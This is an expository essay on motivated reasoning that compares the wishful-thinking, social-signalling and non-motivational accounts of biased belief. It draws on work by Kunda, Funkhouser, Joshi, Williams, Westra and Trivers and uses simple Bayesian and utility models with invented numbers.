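# The Social Account of Motivated Reasoning: Whether People Believe What Serves Them Socially or What They Wish Were True

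## What motivated reasoning is and what the accounts disagree about

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that is biased, usually without the person's awareness, towards a conclusion they favour for reasons other than the evidence. A smoker who finds a flaw in every study of lung disease may be doing it, and so may a voter who excuses one politician for something they would condemn in another. Most of the psychologists, economists, political scientists and philosophers who study motivated reasoning accept that it exists, but they disagree about what causes it and how much of the behaviour given that name is motivated at all.

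According to the wishful-thinking account, people lean towards a belief because they want it to be true or because holding it is pleasant. According to the social account, they do so because of how others will respond to them for holding it, for example with trust or ridicule. Defenders of the non-motivational account attribute differences in belief between groups to ordinary error and to differences in information, trust and starting beliefs, rather than to a desire to reach a particular conclusion.

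### How a goal can bias thought

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) gave the field much of its vocabulary. She defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". This definition is broad enough to cover both a wish to be healthy and a wish to agree with one's friends, so it leaves open whether people believe what they wish were true or what serves them socially.

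Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular answer. Accuracy goals usually make people think harder. In a simulated murder trial run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, participants gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first if they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their judgement of guilt to others. Learning this after seeing the evidence made no difference. The participants had no reason to prefer either verdict, which suggests that an audience does not create bias by itself and that it matters whether the audience wants a particular answer.

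Directional goals have limits too. In Kunda's view, people cannot simply decide to believe what suits them. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They don't notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, and that with a different goal they might have built the opposite case. Following earlier writers, she called this an "illusion of objectivity". A classic experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith shows the limit. Students who had agreed to describe a dull task as very enjoyable and exciting later viewed it more favorably, but they rated it only 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5, far below what their descriptions implied.

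A goal can bias what people remember. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong persuaded some students that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was, then asked for memories of their own behaviour. The first group was more likely to begin with introverted memories and produced more of them. A goal can also change how much proof people require. Sherman and Kunda had people read about a study in which caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine was harmful, and light drinkers who read that it was protective, listed fewer strengths in the method and rated it as less sound. They could still tell the method's better parts from its worse ones, but they rated all of them lower. A goal can also affect what people choose to read or whom they ask, which is called selective search, though Kunda largely left this out of her review.

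She also raised the possibility that the motive only determines which question people ask themselves. A person who would like to be outgoing asks "Am I extraverted?" and then, out of ordinary habit, looks for instances that fit the hypothesis. Students whom an experimenter merely asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves than students asked whether they were introverted. If that is the mechanism, motivated and unmotivated thinkers may go through the same steps once they have asked the question, which would make motivated reasoning harder to study.

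### What remains unclear in the concept

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, found the basic effect robust and much of the rest unsettled. The evidence is stronger for some routes to motivated reasoning than for others. A meta-analysis of selective memory found a small average effect that varied a great deal between studies. People generally prefer to read what agrees with them, but that varies too, and the behaviour is ambiguous because someone who studies the other side's arguments closely may be doing it to rebut them. Uneven evaluation of evidence is the clearest case, though researchers still argue over whether people apply different rules to unwelcome evidence or simply scrutinise it for longer.

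It is also unclear which goals matter. A coffee drinker might dismiss a health warning because it spoils the pleasure of the next cup, or because it threatens their sense of being a coffee drinker. Hutmacher and colleagues lean towards relevance to identity as the main variable, but note that similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks that have nothing to do with the self. Even if they are right, this does little to decide between the wishful-thinking and social accounts, which disagree about whether identity matters as a private source of pride or as a public sign of group membership.

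Their remaining worry is that people often already believe what they want to be true, so a biased judgement may reflect that desire or the prior belief (the problem of confounded priors). They think it plausible that both contribute.

### Belief, rationality and kinds of explanation

Distinguishing belief from assertion helps keep the dispute from becoming one about words. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude of regarding something as true, which typically disposes a person to act as if it were. Assertion is something a person does in front of others, and people can assert things they don't believe. For example, a man who tells his friends that a bridge is about to collapse but drives his children over it every morning probably doesn't believe what he told them. The social account holds that social pressure changes what people regard as true, which is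 a stronger claim than the undisputed one that it changes what they say.

Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, distinguishes epistemic rationality, which means forming beliefs in response to the evidence, from instrumental rationality, which means acting in ways that serve one's goals. The two can conflict. For example, a single voter gains very little from an accurate view of trade policy and may gain friends from an inaccurate one. Many writers who think partisans are biased therefore consider the bias epistemically irrational but instrumentally rational.

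The usual yardstick for epistemic rationality is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E arrives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true. A resident of a town whose main employer is a chemical works might start out 60% confident that the local water is safe. She then sees a worrying test result that would turn up 20% of the time if the water were safe and 70% of the time if it were not. The probability that the water is safe and the test gives this result is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability that the water is unsafe and the test gives this result is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Her confidence that the water is safe should therefore fall to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.28), or 30%.

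Williams points out that people break this rule for many reasons, including carelessness and mental shortcuts, so breaking it does not prove a motive. Someone who follows it perfectly can still be wrong if their evidence is misleading.

Explanations also come at different levels. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism at work in a person now, while an evolutionary one describes why that kind of mechanism spread. Williams complains that theories which explain loyalty to a group by the good feelings it brings are at best proximate. They don't explain why the mind evolved to enjoy such loyalty, since a private feeling does nothing for survival or reproduction unless it changes behaviour. But the same belief may both have felt good and have kept our ancestors on good terms with their allies, so evidence of pleasure does not refute a social origin. Nor does a belief's social origin show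 that the people who hold it are thinking about an audience.

### A small model

A formula makes the disagreement easier to state. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities. Let p be the probability that the evidence supports, and q the probability that the person actually holds. Suppose that q settles, without any conscious calculation, wherever it makes this quantity largest:

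v·q − (k/2)(q − p)²

The first term is the reward that comes with the belief, and v is how much each unit of confidence brings. The second is the cost of being wrong about the evidence. It grows with the square of the distance between q and p, and k sets how steeply. Raising q a little brings in v and costs k(q − p), so it stops being worthwhile where the two are equal. That gives

q = p + v/k

kept between 0 and 1. For the resident, p = 0.3. With v = 0.1 and k = 0.5, q comes out at 0.5: the evidence favours danger by seven to three, and she feels undecided. Going further would not pay. At q = 0.9 the reward is 0.09 and the cost is also 0.09, which leaves her worse off than if she had stayed at 0.3. For a water engineer whose job depends on getting the answer right, k might be 5, and the same reward would move the belief only to 0.32.

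Economists commonly model motivated belief as a trade of this general kind, according to *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023). *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) uses a similar model, in which a person rates how likely a message is to be true. The payoff falls with the square of the rating's error and, when the message is good news, includes a bonus proportional to the rating. The best rating is then the probability the evidence supports plus half the bonus rate, which is the formula above with k equal to 2.

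The simple version lets a reward raise belief in a claim from 0 to 0.2 even when the evidence rules the claim out completely, which is hard to reconcile with Kunda's point about needing a plausible case. Other models avoid this by multiplying instead of adding. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) gives each possible state of the world extra weight according to how well off the person would be in it, so a probability of zero stays at zero. In that model, the resident would reach 0.5 if "safe" carried seven-thirds the weight of "unsafe". The simple version also implies that caring more about accuracy always shrinks the bias. Kunda suspected that caring more might sometimes increase it, by making people work harder at their justifications, though Hutmacher and colleagues cite experiments in which incentives for accuracy reduced bias somewhat.

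The accounts disagree mostly about v. On the wishful-thinking account, v comes from comfort. The resident drinks the water every day, and it is more pleasant to think it harmless. Economists call the pleasure of looking forward to a good outcome anticipatory utility. On the social account, v comes from other people. Her friends work at the plant and regard its critics as traitors, so believing the water is safe marks her as one of them. Signalling theory develops this idea. On the non-motivational account, v is zero. If she is more confident than an outsider that the water is safe, either her p is different because she has read different reports or trusts different experts, or she has made a mistake that she might equally have made in the other direction.

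### Belief as an unconscious wager

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, offers a fuller model with the same division between evidence and reward. It has two unconscious stages. In the first, the mind uses Bayes' rule to assign each hypothesis a probability. In the second, it combines these probabilities with the value of accepting each hypothesis if it is true and if it is false, and the hypothesis with the highest expected value becomes the conscious belief. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain. Suppose a person assigns climate change a probability of 0.2 in the first stage, and accepting it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false. The expected value of accepting it is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If denying it has an expected value of 2, the person believes in climate change even though their own reading of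 the evidence makes it unlikely. Their confidence in the belief is the difference between the two values, 1.6.

Rigoli's main example is a woman called Sally, whose friends ridicule people who worry about the climate. She wants her friends' admiration and ends up believing there is nothing to worry about, which illustrates the social account. In a second version, Sally is terrified by the forecasts. Dismissing a real danger now looks far worse to her than fearing a false one, and she comes to believe the danger is real. Neither the social account nor wishful thinking explains this second belief well, because it isn't comforting and nobody is rewarding her for it. Its value comes from one mistake being worse than the other.

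The loosest version of wishful thinking is also incomplete under Rigoli's model, where merely wanting something to be true produces no bias. Suppose the resident would be better off if the water were safe. If it is safe, she benefits whether or not she believes it is, so the benefit adds the same amount to the value of accepting the claim and to the value of rejecting it, and cancels out. The small formula gives the same result because v counts only the benefit of holding the belief. A defender of wishful thinking has to add that holding the belief is itself a benefit, for instance because it feels good.

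Rigoli relies mainly on experiments in which one kind of error is worse than the other. In one, by Harris and colleagues, participants estimated the chance that a child would pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. Their estimates were higher when the father could respond to them by putting up a fence than when he could do nothing. Rigoli interprets this as motivation influencing belief. That may be right, but participants whose answers could get a fence built had a reason to give a high number whatever they privately thought, so the result does not clearly separate what they believed from what they said. Rigoli does insist on that distinction elsewhere. In his view, theories in which people consciously choose which beliefs to express are not theories of motivated reasoning.

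The accounts also disagree about whether biases are inherited or computed as a belief forms. In error management theory, an evolutionary account of bias, natural selection favored fixed leanings over many generations, based on the consequences of different mistakes. In Rigoli's model, the brain weighs those consequences as it forms a belief, so a bias should change when the rewards do. This matters for the social account because an inherited leaning towards one conclusion is not flexible enough to explain a belief that changes with a person's current audience.

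### Combining the accounts

None of these explanations excludes the others. The resident's v of 0.1 could consist of 0.04 for comfort and 0.06 for approval, and her p could also be inaccurate because the local paper never printed the test result. Williams describes the motivational and non-motivational camps as the ends of a continuum. The useful question is how much each explanation matters for different beliefs.

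A single belief rarely shows which reward, if any, shaped it. With k at 0.5, a q of 0.5 could come from p = 0.3 and a reward of 0.1, from either comfort or approval, or from p = 0.5 and no reward. Cases where comfort and approval push the belief in opposite directions are more informative. Suppose the claim is that the water is poisoned, the evidence again supports 0.3, and the person belongs to a group of activists who admire alarm. The belief is frightening, so comfort contributes −0.05, while approval contributes 0.1. With k still at 0.5, comfort alone would lower q to 0.2, approval alone would raise it to 0.5, and both together would raise it to 0.4.

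## Beliefs as signals of membership and loyalty

An activist who believes, against the evidence, that her water is poisoned gets no comfort from the belief. Any reward it brings her probably comes from other activists. Several philosophers argue that beliefs like hers show others whose side a person is on. Eric Funkhouser, who has developed the idea furthest, thinks some beliefs are literally signals, as a peacock's tail is.

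### How a belief could become a signal

Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, defines a signal as something "successfully designed or selected to communicate information", so that a receiver will detect it and respond by behaving differently. The peacock's tail is a signal because peahens respond to it and their responses explain why it grew so large. Mud on a man's boots shows that he has crossed a field, but he didn't get muddy in order to show it, so biologists would call the mud a cue. A climate sceptic's friends may be able to guess from his belief how he votes, but the belief is a signal only if their reaction is part of the reason he holds it, holds it so firmly, or mentions it so often.

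Funkhouser builds his argument in stages, starting with an animal that treats other animals as moving objects. Its beliefs, if it has any, help it only by guiding its own actions, and true beliefs usually do that best. An animal that recognises goals in others can also signal an intention, as a gorilla does when it uses eye contact to draw a person's attention to a latch it wants them to open. Humans can also recognise beliefs. By the age of about four and a half, most children can predict that someone who was out of the room when a marble was moved will look for it in the old place. People can therefore respond to a belief before its holder has acted on it. For example, an employer may hire a candidate partly because the candidate believes in her own competence, without having seen her work.

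Nobody can see a belief directly. In *Thoughts for Sale* (2022), a short piece for a Cardiff University blog, Funkhouser notes that people infer beliefs from words, behaviour and facial expressions, and then treat the believer differently. Daniel Williams said in an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea, *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, that this inference is good enough for signalling as long as people generally say what they think.

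To serve as a signal, a belief must be detectable and must also give others information they want. A woman's neighbours can easily discover her opinion about the quickest way home, but they have little reason to care about it. Her moral, religious and political opinions may help them judge whether she will keep a promise and decide whether to trust her with money or start a project with her. Funkhouser considers these opinions good candidates for signals, and they are also the ones that people discuss and display.

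Finally, the audience's reaction has to shape what people believe. This requires that beliefs or habits of belief vary, persist in one person or pass between people, and spread or fade according to how others respond. Natural selection may have favoured broad tendencies, such as thinking well of oneself and one's group, but it is far too slow to have produced opinions about face masks. Funkhouser attributes most belief signals to culture and individual learning. A teenager might repeat a joke about a rival party, enjoy the laugh and gradually come to think the party ridiculous. *Explaining costly religious practices* defends signalling theory on similar grounds. The theory needs payoffs and a process that moves people towards options with higher payoffs. That process can be learning or deliberate choice, and it does not involve genes in the economist Michael Spence's model of job-market signalling.

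Funkhouser describes four ways a belief can become a signal. People may display a belief they already hold more prominently, or they may exaggerate it. The set of believers may change until it consists mostly of people who want the association. Or someone may adopt a new belief solely for its effect on others. Some of these support the social account much less than others. A man who puts a long-held opinion on a bumper sticker is signalling, but his reasoning may be sound. Evidence that a belief identifies Republicans, or even that they advertise it to identify themselves, therefore doesn't show that they hold it for that purpose.

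### When social rewards should win

Funkhouser admits that few of the beliefs people can detect ever become signals. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi is more specific about which ones should. Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, expects social rewards to shape belief where three conditions hold together:

- being wrong costs the individual almost nothing;
- other people watch the belief closely and reward or punish it;
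- the evidence is complicated enough that nobody can easily check the claim.

Joshi calls the beliefs that meet these conditions creedal. They include many religious and ideological beliefs, and the stories that rival nations or sects tell about who wronged whom. In the model of the water belief, the first condition makes k small and the second makes v large. The third has no term in the model, but it corresponds to Kunda's point that people need a case they find convincing. Joshi doubts that many people could believe that 2 + 2 = 5 even for a billion dollars. Someone who thinks that Theresa May was prime minister in 2000 will probably give up the idea after a quick search, but a supporter of the worse of two economic policies can go on finding genuine points in its favour for years.

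Joshi argues that the first condition can hold even in politics, where mistakes can kill people, and gives the example of a climate sceptic called Susan. A bad climate policy could be disastrous for society and for Susan, but her opinion has almost no effect on which policy she gets. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has also emphasised this argument, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that a better policy is worth $10,000 to Susan and that correcting her belief would give her a one-in-ten-million chance of bringing it about. The expected benefit is $10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.001, or a tenth of a cent. Suppose too that changing her mind carries a 5% chance of losing relationships worth $2,000 to her. The expected cost is 0.05 × $2,000 = $100, which is a hundred thousand times the expected benefit.

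This calculation leaves out the benefit to everyone else. If the policy were worth $10,000 to each of 300 million people, and Susan cared about all of them as much as about herself, the expected benefit would be $300,000. The benefit would match the $100 even if she cared about each of them only a three-thousandth as much as herself. On these numbers, Joshi is wrong to say that being well informed brings very little benefit even to an altruist. A better defence of the argument is that Susan never experiences the benefit. She would notice her friends' coldness the same evening, while nobody can learn from a one-in-ten-million chance of improving a policy. The argument is therefore more convincing as a description of what people learn from experience to believe than as a rational and decent voter's calculation.

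The same belief can meet the conditions in one place but not in another, because people depend on the good opinion of different groups. In many communities an unbeliever risks ostracism or violence. A young professional in New York or Paris loses little by being an atheist and may lose more by being devout, so Joshi thinks his argument applies less to religious belief there.

Kevin Simler's essay "Crony Beliefs" (2016) explains the same idea by comparing the mind to a company that hires most employees on merit but also hires a few cronies to please the people in power at city hall. People likewise keep some beliefs because they are accurate and useful, and others because they please people who matter. A crony needs protection from an ordinary performance review, so Simler expects people to be defensive about such beliefs and reluctant to bet on them. The analogy helps explain why a mind might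 hide the real reason for a belief from itself. It is less useful for identifying such beliefs, since people can also be defensive about carefully reasoned conclusions.

Williams takes the broadest view, proposing in *Socially adaptive belief* that people sometimes form beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to respond well to them. He uses this to explain several things that psychologists usually study separately, including why people overrate themselves and invent reasons after the fact. In *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), he divides socially adaptive beliefs into those that people benefit from spreading, such as flattering views of themselves and their groups, and those that signal their traits and loyalties. He also argues that the long tradition of explaining self-deception by emotional needs is largely mistaken. If so, societies can do more to reduce bias than that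 tradition suggests, because they can change what they reward even though they cannot make reality less painful.

### Why an absurd belief may work better

A signal of membership has to distinguish members from everyone else, and sensible beliefs do this badly. In *Coalitional Instincts*, an essay for Edge, the anthropologist John Tooby argues that the further a belief departs from neutral truth, the better it affirms a group's identity. Practical truths make poor signals because any honest person might state them, whatever their loyalties.

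Bayes' rule shows how much more strongly a bizarre belief can signal group membership than a plausible one. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to belong to a group or not, and that 90% of members and 60% of outsiders hold some plausible belief. Learning that the stranger holds it raises the probability of membership from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If 40% of members and 1% of outsiders hold a bizarre belief, learning that the stranger holds it raises the probability from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.01), or about 98%.

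In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, Williams develops the hypothesis that groups embrace beliefs that outsiders find absurd in order to signal commitment. Commitment is more than membership, since a member may be planning to leave. Outsiders' contempt makes the signal informative by deterring people who are less committed. For example, acceptance by the group might be worth 100 to someone who means to stay for life and 20 to someone who is passing through. The harm from outsiders' ridicule might be 10 for the first person, who hardly deals with them, and 50 for the second. Professing the absurd belief would then leave the first person 90 better off and the second 30 worse off, so only the committed person would have a reason to do it. If the belief were merely a little odd and the harm were only 2 and 10, both would profess it and the group could not tell which of them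 would stay.

On this view, the content of the belief hardly matters. *The origin and function of arbitrary signals* models a controversy between two groups in which the same act improves a person's reputation with one group and damages it with the other. In this model, a false statement unrelated to the controversy can serve as a signal if others treat it as one.

A group might also hold absurd beliefs for other reasons. In *Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and Functions of Falsehood*, Petersen and colleagues suggest that hostile rumours not only signal commitment but also mobilise a group against its enemies and focus its members' attention on the same thing. A rumour that spread for either of the latter reasons might become a sign of membership only later, or never. *Religious Beliefs are Shibboleths*, on Simler's site Melting Asphalt, suggests that a community that punishes heresy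 as a form of cheating can sustain belief in almost anything, and it treats a strange doctrine as a measure of how tightly the community holds together. If so, an observer may learn more from the doctrine about the group than about any one member's loyalty, since every member has to accept it.

There is also a limit to how absurd these beliefs can be. Williams accepts that people can talk themselves into a belief only if they can find plausible-sounding reasons for it. A claim that anyone can disprove by looking out of the window would separate members from outsiders very well, but hardly anybody could sincerely believe it. The theory therefore predicts beliefs that sound ridiculous to outsiders but are difficult to refute, such as belief in secret plots or the doctrine of the Trinity.

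In the Hear This Idea interview, Williams proposed four marks of a signalling belief. Outsiders rarely hold it, its holders advertise it, it is most common among those with the greatest need to prove their loyalty, and it affects their other beliefs and actions less than its content would suggest. He doesn't regard any one of these as sufficient. The first two would also fit an unusual belief that members picked up from the same newspaper and thought important enough to mention. The third is more useful because a person's need to prove loyalty can change while the information available to them stays the same. If newcomers and members under suspicion hold the belief more firmly than secure members who have read the same things, that gives the signalling explanation some support, although they might only be expressing the belief more forcefully.

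### Why not merely pretend?

Outsiders ridicule people for what they say. A woman who announces that the moon landings were fake will lose the same acquaintances whether or not she means it. The argument that people signal loyalty by inviting ridicule therefore explains why they would profess strange things, but not by itself why they would believe them. *social obfuscations* (2022), a blog post on Joshi's paper, similarly argues that nothing in Joshi's argument requires beliefs and that it would apply equally well to public claims.

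Defenders of the signalling view reply that pretence is harder than it seems. Funkhouser points out that anyone can put on a shirt or assert a sentence, so a sensible audience looks for evidence of what a person really thinks. Joshi adds that beliefs show in unguarded remarks and actions, that people have evolved some ability to detect insincerity, and that it is uncomfortable to say one thing and think another. A pretender also has to keep track of who is listening. The simplest way to avoid these difficulties is to believe what one says. A related argument is that people also deceive themselves in order to persuade others.

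This reply is strongest where Joshi's first condition holds. Suppose Susan privately accepts climate science, keeps quiet about it and has a 1% chance of exposure. If exposure would lose her $2,000 worth of relationships, pretending has an expected cost of $20, while sincere denial costs her a tenth of a cent in worse policy. She gains almost nothing by keeping an accurate private opinion. But believing that vaccines don't work can harm the believer's health, so there is a stronger case for only pretending to believe it. The theory ought to predict more hypocrisy as the personal stakes rise, with people repeating the group's view in public and quietly acting on a different one.

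Funkhouser accepts much of this. He expects people to signal with a sincere belief only when easier or more credible methods are unavailable, and he asks whether someone could just wear a red hat or lie. Williams agrees that behaviour that only looks like belief often serves as a signal, as when 62% of Democrats in one poll said they would rather a meteor destroyed humanity than see Donald Trump re-elected. The argument from the drawbacks of pretending therefore shows that sincere signalling beliefs are possible and, in some settings, likely, but how common they are is an empirical question.

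### Are these states beliefs?

On the page for his book project, *the signaling mind*, Funkhouser writes that beliefs that signal membership and loyalty are "both genuine beliefs and literal signals". This is easier to defend because he requires only that a person generally and seriously accept something as true for it to count as a belief. He allows that motives other than accuracy can produce this acceptance, although reason sets some limits. In *A tribal mind* (2020), he applies the signaling model to climate change denial and religious belief.

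The philosopher Neil Levy found Funkhouser's original case persuasive but too narrow. In *Showing our seams* (2018), he argued that it left out beliefs that signal something to oneself and signals that fall short of full belief. He also thought the latter had a better claim to be a distinct psychological kind than the beliefs Funkhouser had identified.

Funkhouser's 2021 paper includes self-signals in the theory. A man who overrates his talents may gain self-esteem or motivation from this belief even if nobody else hears about it. This addition makes the theory more complete but weakens its contrast with wishful thinking. If the reward is a better opinion of oneself, it is a private pleasure, so evidence for such self-signals is not evidence that an audience shaped the belief.

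Levy's other point raises the question of whether people fully believe the strange things they profess. Much of the evidence concerns how little they act on these claims. According to the philosopher Evan Westra, millions of people accepted the "Pizzagate" story during the 2016 American election, which claimed that leading Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a rifle to free the children, and some others posted bad reviews of the restaurant, but very few did anything one would expect of someone who believed children were held captive there. The anthropologist Scott Atran similarly observed that the Itza' Maya do not behave as if many of their supernatural claims were literally true.

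Some philosophers distinguish between two attitudes. Van Leeuwen (2026) uses the term "religious credence" for a form of imagining that people maintain regardless of the evidence, and contrasts it with factual belief, which changes in response to evidence. He thinks that political claims can become objects of the same attitude once they mark identity, and writes that "Anything can be sacralized". On this view, some of the best examples of signalling beliefs aren't factual beliefs. The social account would then explain a kind of imaginative commitment, and its defenders would need other examples to show that social rewards change what people take to be true.

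Levy, in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, resists this conclusion, arguing that some reports of weird beliefs are insincere and that the content of the beliefs explains much of the remaining evidence without a second attitude. Inaction is weak evidence on its own. Many people sincerely think that a small donation could save a child's life and don't make one. A believer in Pizzagate might have failed to act because they feared armed criminals or assumed that the police were in on the plot. Other philosophers explain the inaction by supposing that the mind stores beliefs in fragments, so that a belief which comes to mind at a rally may not come to mind elsewhere.

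Westra argues in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* that people use two concepts to think about the beliefs of others. The epistemic concept covers what a person takes to be true, and it helps predict what they will do. The symbolic concept covers commitments that matter to a person's social identity.

Part of Westra's evidence is people's choice of words. Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen gave participants stories about someone who held that aspirin was not a cure. Participants were much more likely to choose "believe" over "think" when the person's reason was that prayer worked better than when it was that aspirin had failed before. The claim was the same in both stories, so its content cannot explain the difference. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found a similar general pattern among speakers of Fante, Thai, Mandarin and Bislama, although it was weaker in Ghana.

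Heiphetz, Spelke, Harris and Banaji asked adults and children aged five to ten whether two people who disagreed could both be right. Most said no when the disagreement was about the size of germs and yes when it was about which fruit is tastiest. Their answers about whether God can perform miracles fell in between, and adults treated such questions as more like matters of taste than children did. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri told participants about a physics student whose parents had taught her that the sun goes round the earth. She could give the correct answer in class but remained ambivalent about it. Participants were more willing to say that she knew the answer but did not "believe" it than that she knew it but did not "on some level" think it.

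Westra argues that "believe" doesn't just indicate greater confidence, because people's stated confidence in controversial beliefs fluctuates a good deal and many religious people describe struggling with doubt. A belief can be central to someone's identity even if they don't feel sure of it. Some psychologists go further and propose that people have at least two kinds of belief-like attitude, one of which tracks the truth more closely. Westra's argument doesn't depend on that, because people might use two concepts for a single attitude that behaves differently in different circumstances.

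Westra's distinction supports one part of the signalling theory but raises a problem for another. One of his examples is George, who told a television interviewer that Trump was still running the government under Joe Biden. Westra supposes that if George had admitted this was false, his fellow believers would probably have accused him of disloyalty. People don't face that accusation when they change their minds about an ordinary matter, such as where they left a marble. If people do treat giving up certain beliefs as disloyal, Joshi's second condition has a solid basis. But George's friends may care only that he keeps saying the right things and turning up to rallies. They would then have little reason to check whether he thinks the claim is literally true, and so would be less vigilant than Funkhouser's theory needs them to be to make sincerity worthwhile.

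Anna Salamon's essay "Believing In", published on the forum LessWrong in 2024, distinguishes ordinary beliefs from believing *in* something. She compares ordinary beliefs to bets on outcomes that the belief doesn't affect. Believing in something, she suggests, is more like backing a crowdfunding campaign, because the backing helps bring about the result. A woman who says she believes in her brother's new bakery may be promising to help more than predicting that it will make money. This account fits many declarations of loyalty well, and some of these can't be biased predictions because they aren't predictions. It doesn't explain George's case, because his support couldn't change who was president when he spoke.

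### Whether a social origin undermines a belief

Joshi thinks people should be less confident in a belief if they have good reason to suspect that social rewards produced it. John Stuart Mill raised a version of this worry when he remarked that the same causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that Oxford graduates like himself tended to accept a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while Harvard graduates tended to reject it.

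Joshi objects to beliefs that come from a process which would have produced them whether or not they were true. Acquiring a belief by accident is not enough to raise this objection. A man who picks up a history book because his friend is late for coffee may learn something true from it, even though he would have missed it if the friend had been on time. The objection also does not depend on disagreement. People once thought that the sun went round the earth, but this gives modern astronomers no reason for doubt, because they have far better evidence.

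Suppose a woman's community rewards believing a claim so strongly that she would come to believe it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim and learns only that she believes it should become 53% confident (0.9/(0.9 + 0.8)). If she would have believed it only 10% of the time when it was false, her belief would justify 90% confidence, though she may feel equally sure in both cases.

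Joshi adds that a belief someone formed to gain social rewards lacked justification from the start, and learning about the bias only helps them notice this. By contrast, someone who sees a red-looking sheet of paper has a justification for believing it is red, and loses it on finding out that the room has red lighting.

An obvious objection is that this would undermine too many beliefs. Someone who said that aliens built the pyramids would get odd looks, the truth is hard to check personally, and being wrong about it does no harm. Yet nobody should become less confident that humans built them. Joshi replies that the claim isn't a test of loyalty, that the experts face no comparable pressure, and that a person who got this wrong would probably reason badly in ways that did harm them. The second reply seems the most important, and it implies that a belief can meet all three conditions and still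 be well founded if it rests on the work of people who don't face the pressure.

*Social obfuscations* objects that Joshi has only posed a challenge that people can often answer, and hasn't debunked anything. Joshi thinks that evidence of this kind of social influence does debunk a belief, at least in part. But the objection has some force. Joshi's three conditions identify beliefs that social rewards could easily have distorted, but they don't show whether the rewards distorted a particular person's belief or by how much, and the size of the correction depends on both. A group may also reward a belief that has excellent evidence behind it. Someone who examined that evidence carefully, and would have noticed if it were weak, has less reason to retreat from the belief than someone who absorbed it from the group.

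Joshi advises readers to identify the people their success depends on, ask which claims those people would punish them for denying, and become less confident in the claims that also meet the other two conditions. For a professor in California, those people are colleagues, friends and family, and probably not a plumber in Minnesota. Automatically disagreeing with them doesn't solve the problem, because although Joshi's argument doesn't apply to a contrarian, who isn't believing things to please his group, his reasons may be just as bad.

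Williams is less sure that people should follow such advice on their own. Most people find it easy to apply this reasoning to their opponents but very difficult to apply to themselves. In the Hear This Idea interview, he warned that if only the most reflective people lower their confidence, the least reflective will have the most influence on political decisions.

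## Beliefs that help people argue for themselves and their allies

Several theorists think that people acquire many of their beliefs because they have an advocacy goal, the goal of persuading others of a conclusion chosen in advance. Suppose the town holds a public meeting about the chemical works, and the resident who believes her water is safe defends the plant. Her friends there already trust her, but she has to win over undecided neighbours, who will listen more readily if she seems sincere. Her belief now helps her in a different way, by making her a better advocate.

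### Why believing a claim might help someone defend it

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, he argues that a solitary animal would gain little from misrepresenting the world to itself. An animal that lives among others can gain by deceiving them, and they gain by detecting the deception. The stress of knowingly lying may show in a person's eyes, voice or sweating palms, but someone who believes his own false claim gives no such signs.

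von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add two more advantages. Lying takes mental effort, which a sincere speaker saves, and people may punish a sincere mistake less severely than a lie. They also think that overconfidence brings social benefits even when nobody is telling a particular lie.

An example with invented numbers shows when these advantages are worth having. A man is selling a car with a failing gearbox, and he will get an extra $1,000 if the buyer thinks the gearbox is sound. If he lies, he has a 50% chance of convincing the buyer, who will later discover the fault and make him pay back $600. Lying is therefore worth 0.5 × ($1,000 − $600) = $200. If he sincerely believes the gearbox is sound, his chance of convincing the buyer rises to 70%, and the buyer will settle for $200 because he made an honest mistake. That is worth 0.7 × ($1,000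 − $200) = $560. His belief also leads him to do another $150 of damage by driving the car before he sells it, but the remaining $410 is still more than he would get by lying. If the fault were in the brakes, driving without knowing about it might have an expected cost of $2,000, and he would do much better to know the truth. In the earlier formula, q = p + v/k, the advantage in persuading buyers adds to v, and having to drive the car himself raises k.

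Trivers says self-deception generally leaves people with a poor grasp of reality, especially social reality, and an inefficient, fragmented mind. He gives the example of his own petty thefts: for at least forty years, he pocketed other people's pens, lighters and chalk without noticing. Because he was unaware of it, he could act surprised if anyone challenged him, but he also stole the chalk he needed for his own lectures and once took a Jamaican school principal's keys. He thinks self-deception also helped produce disasters such as the American war in Vietnam.

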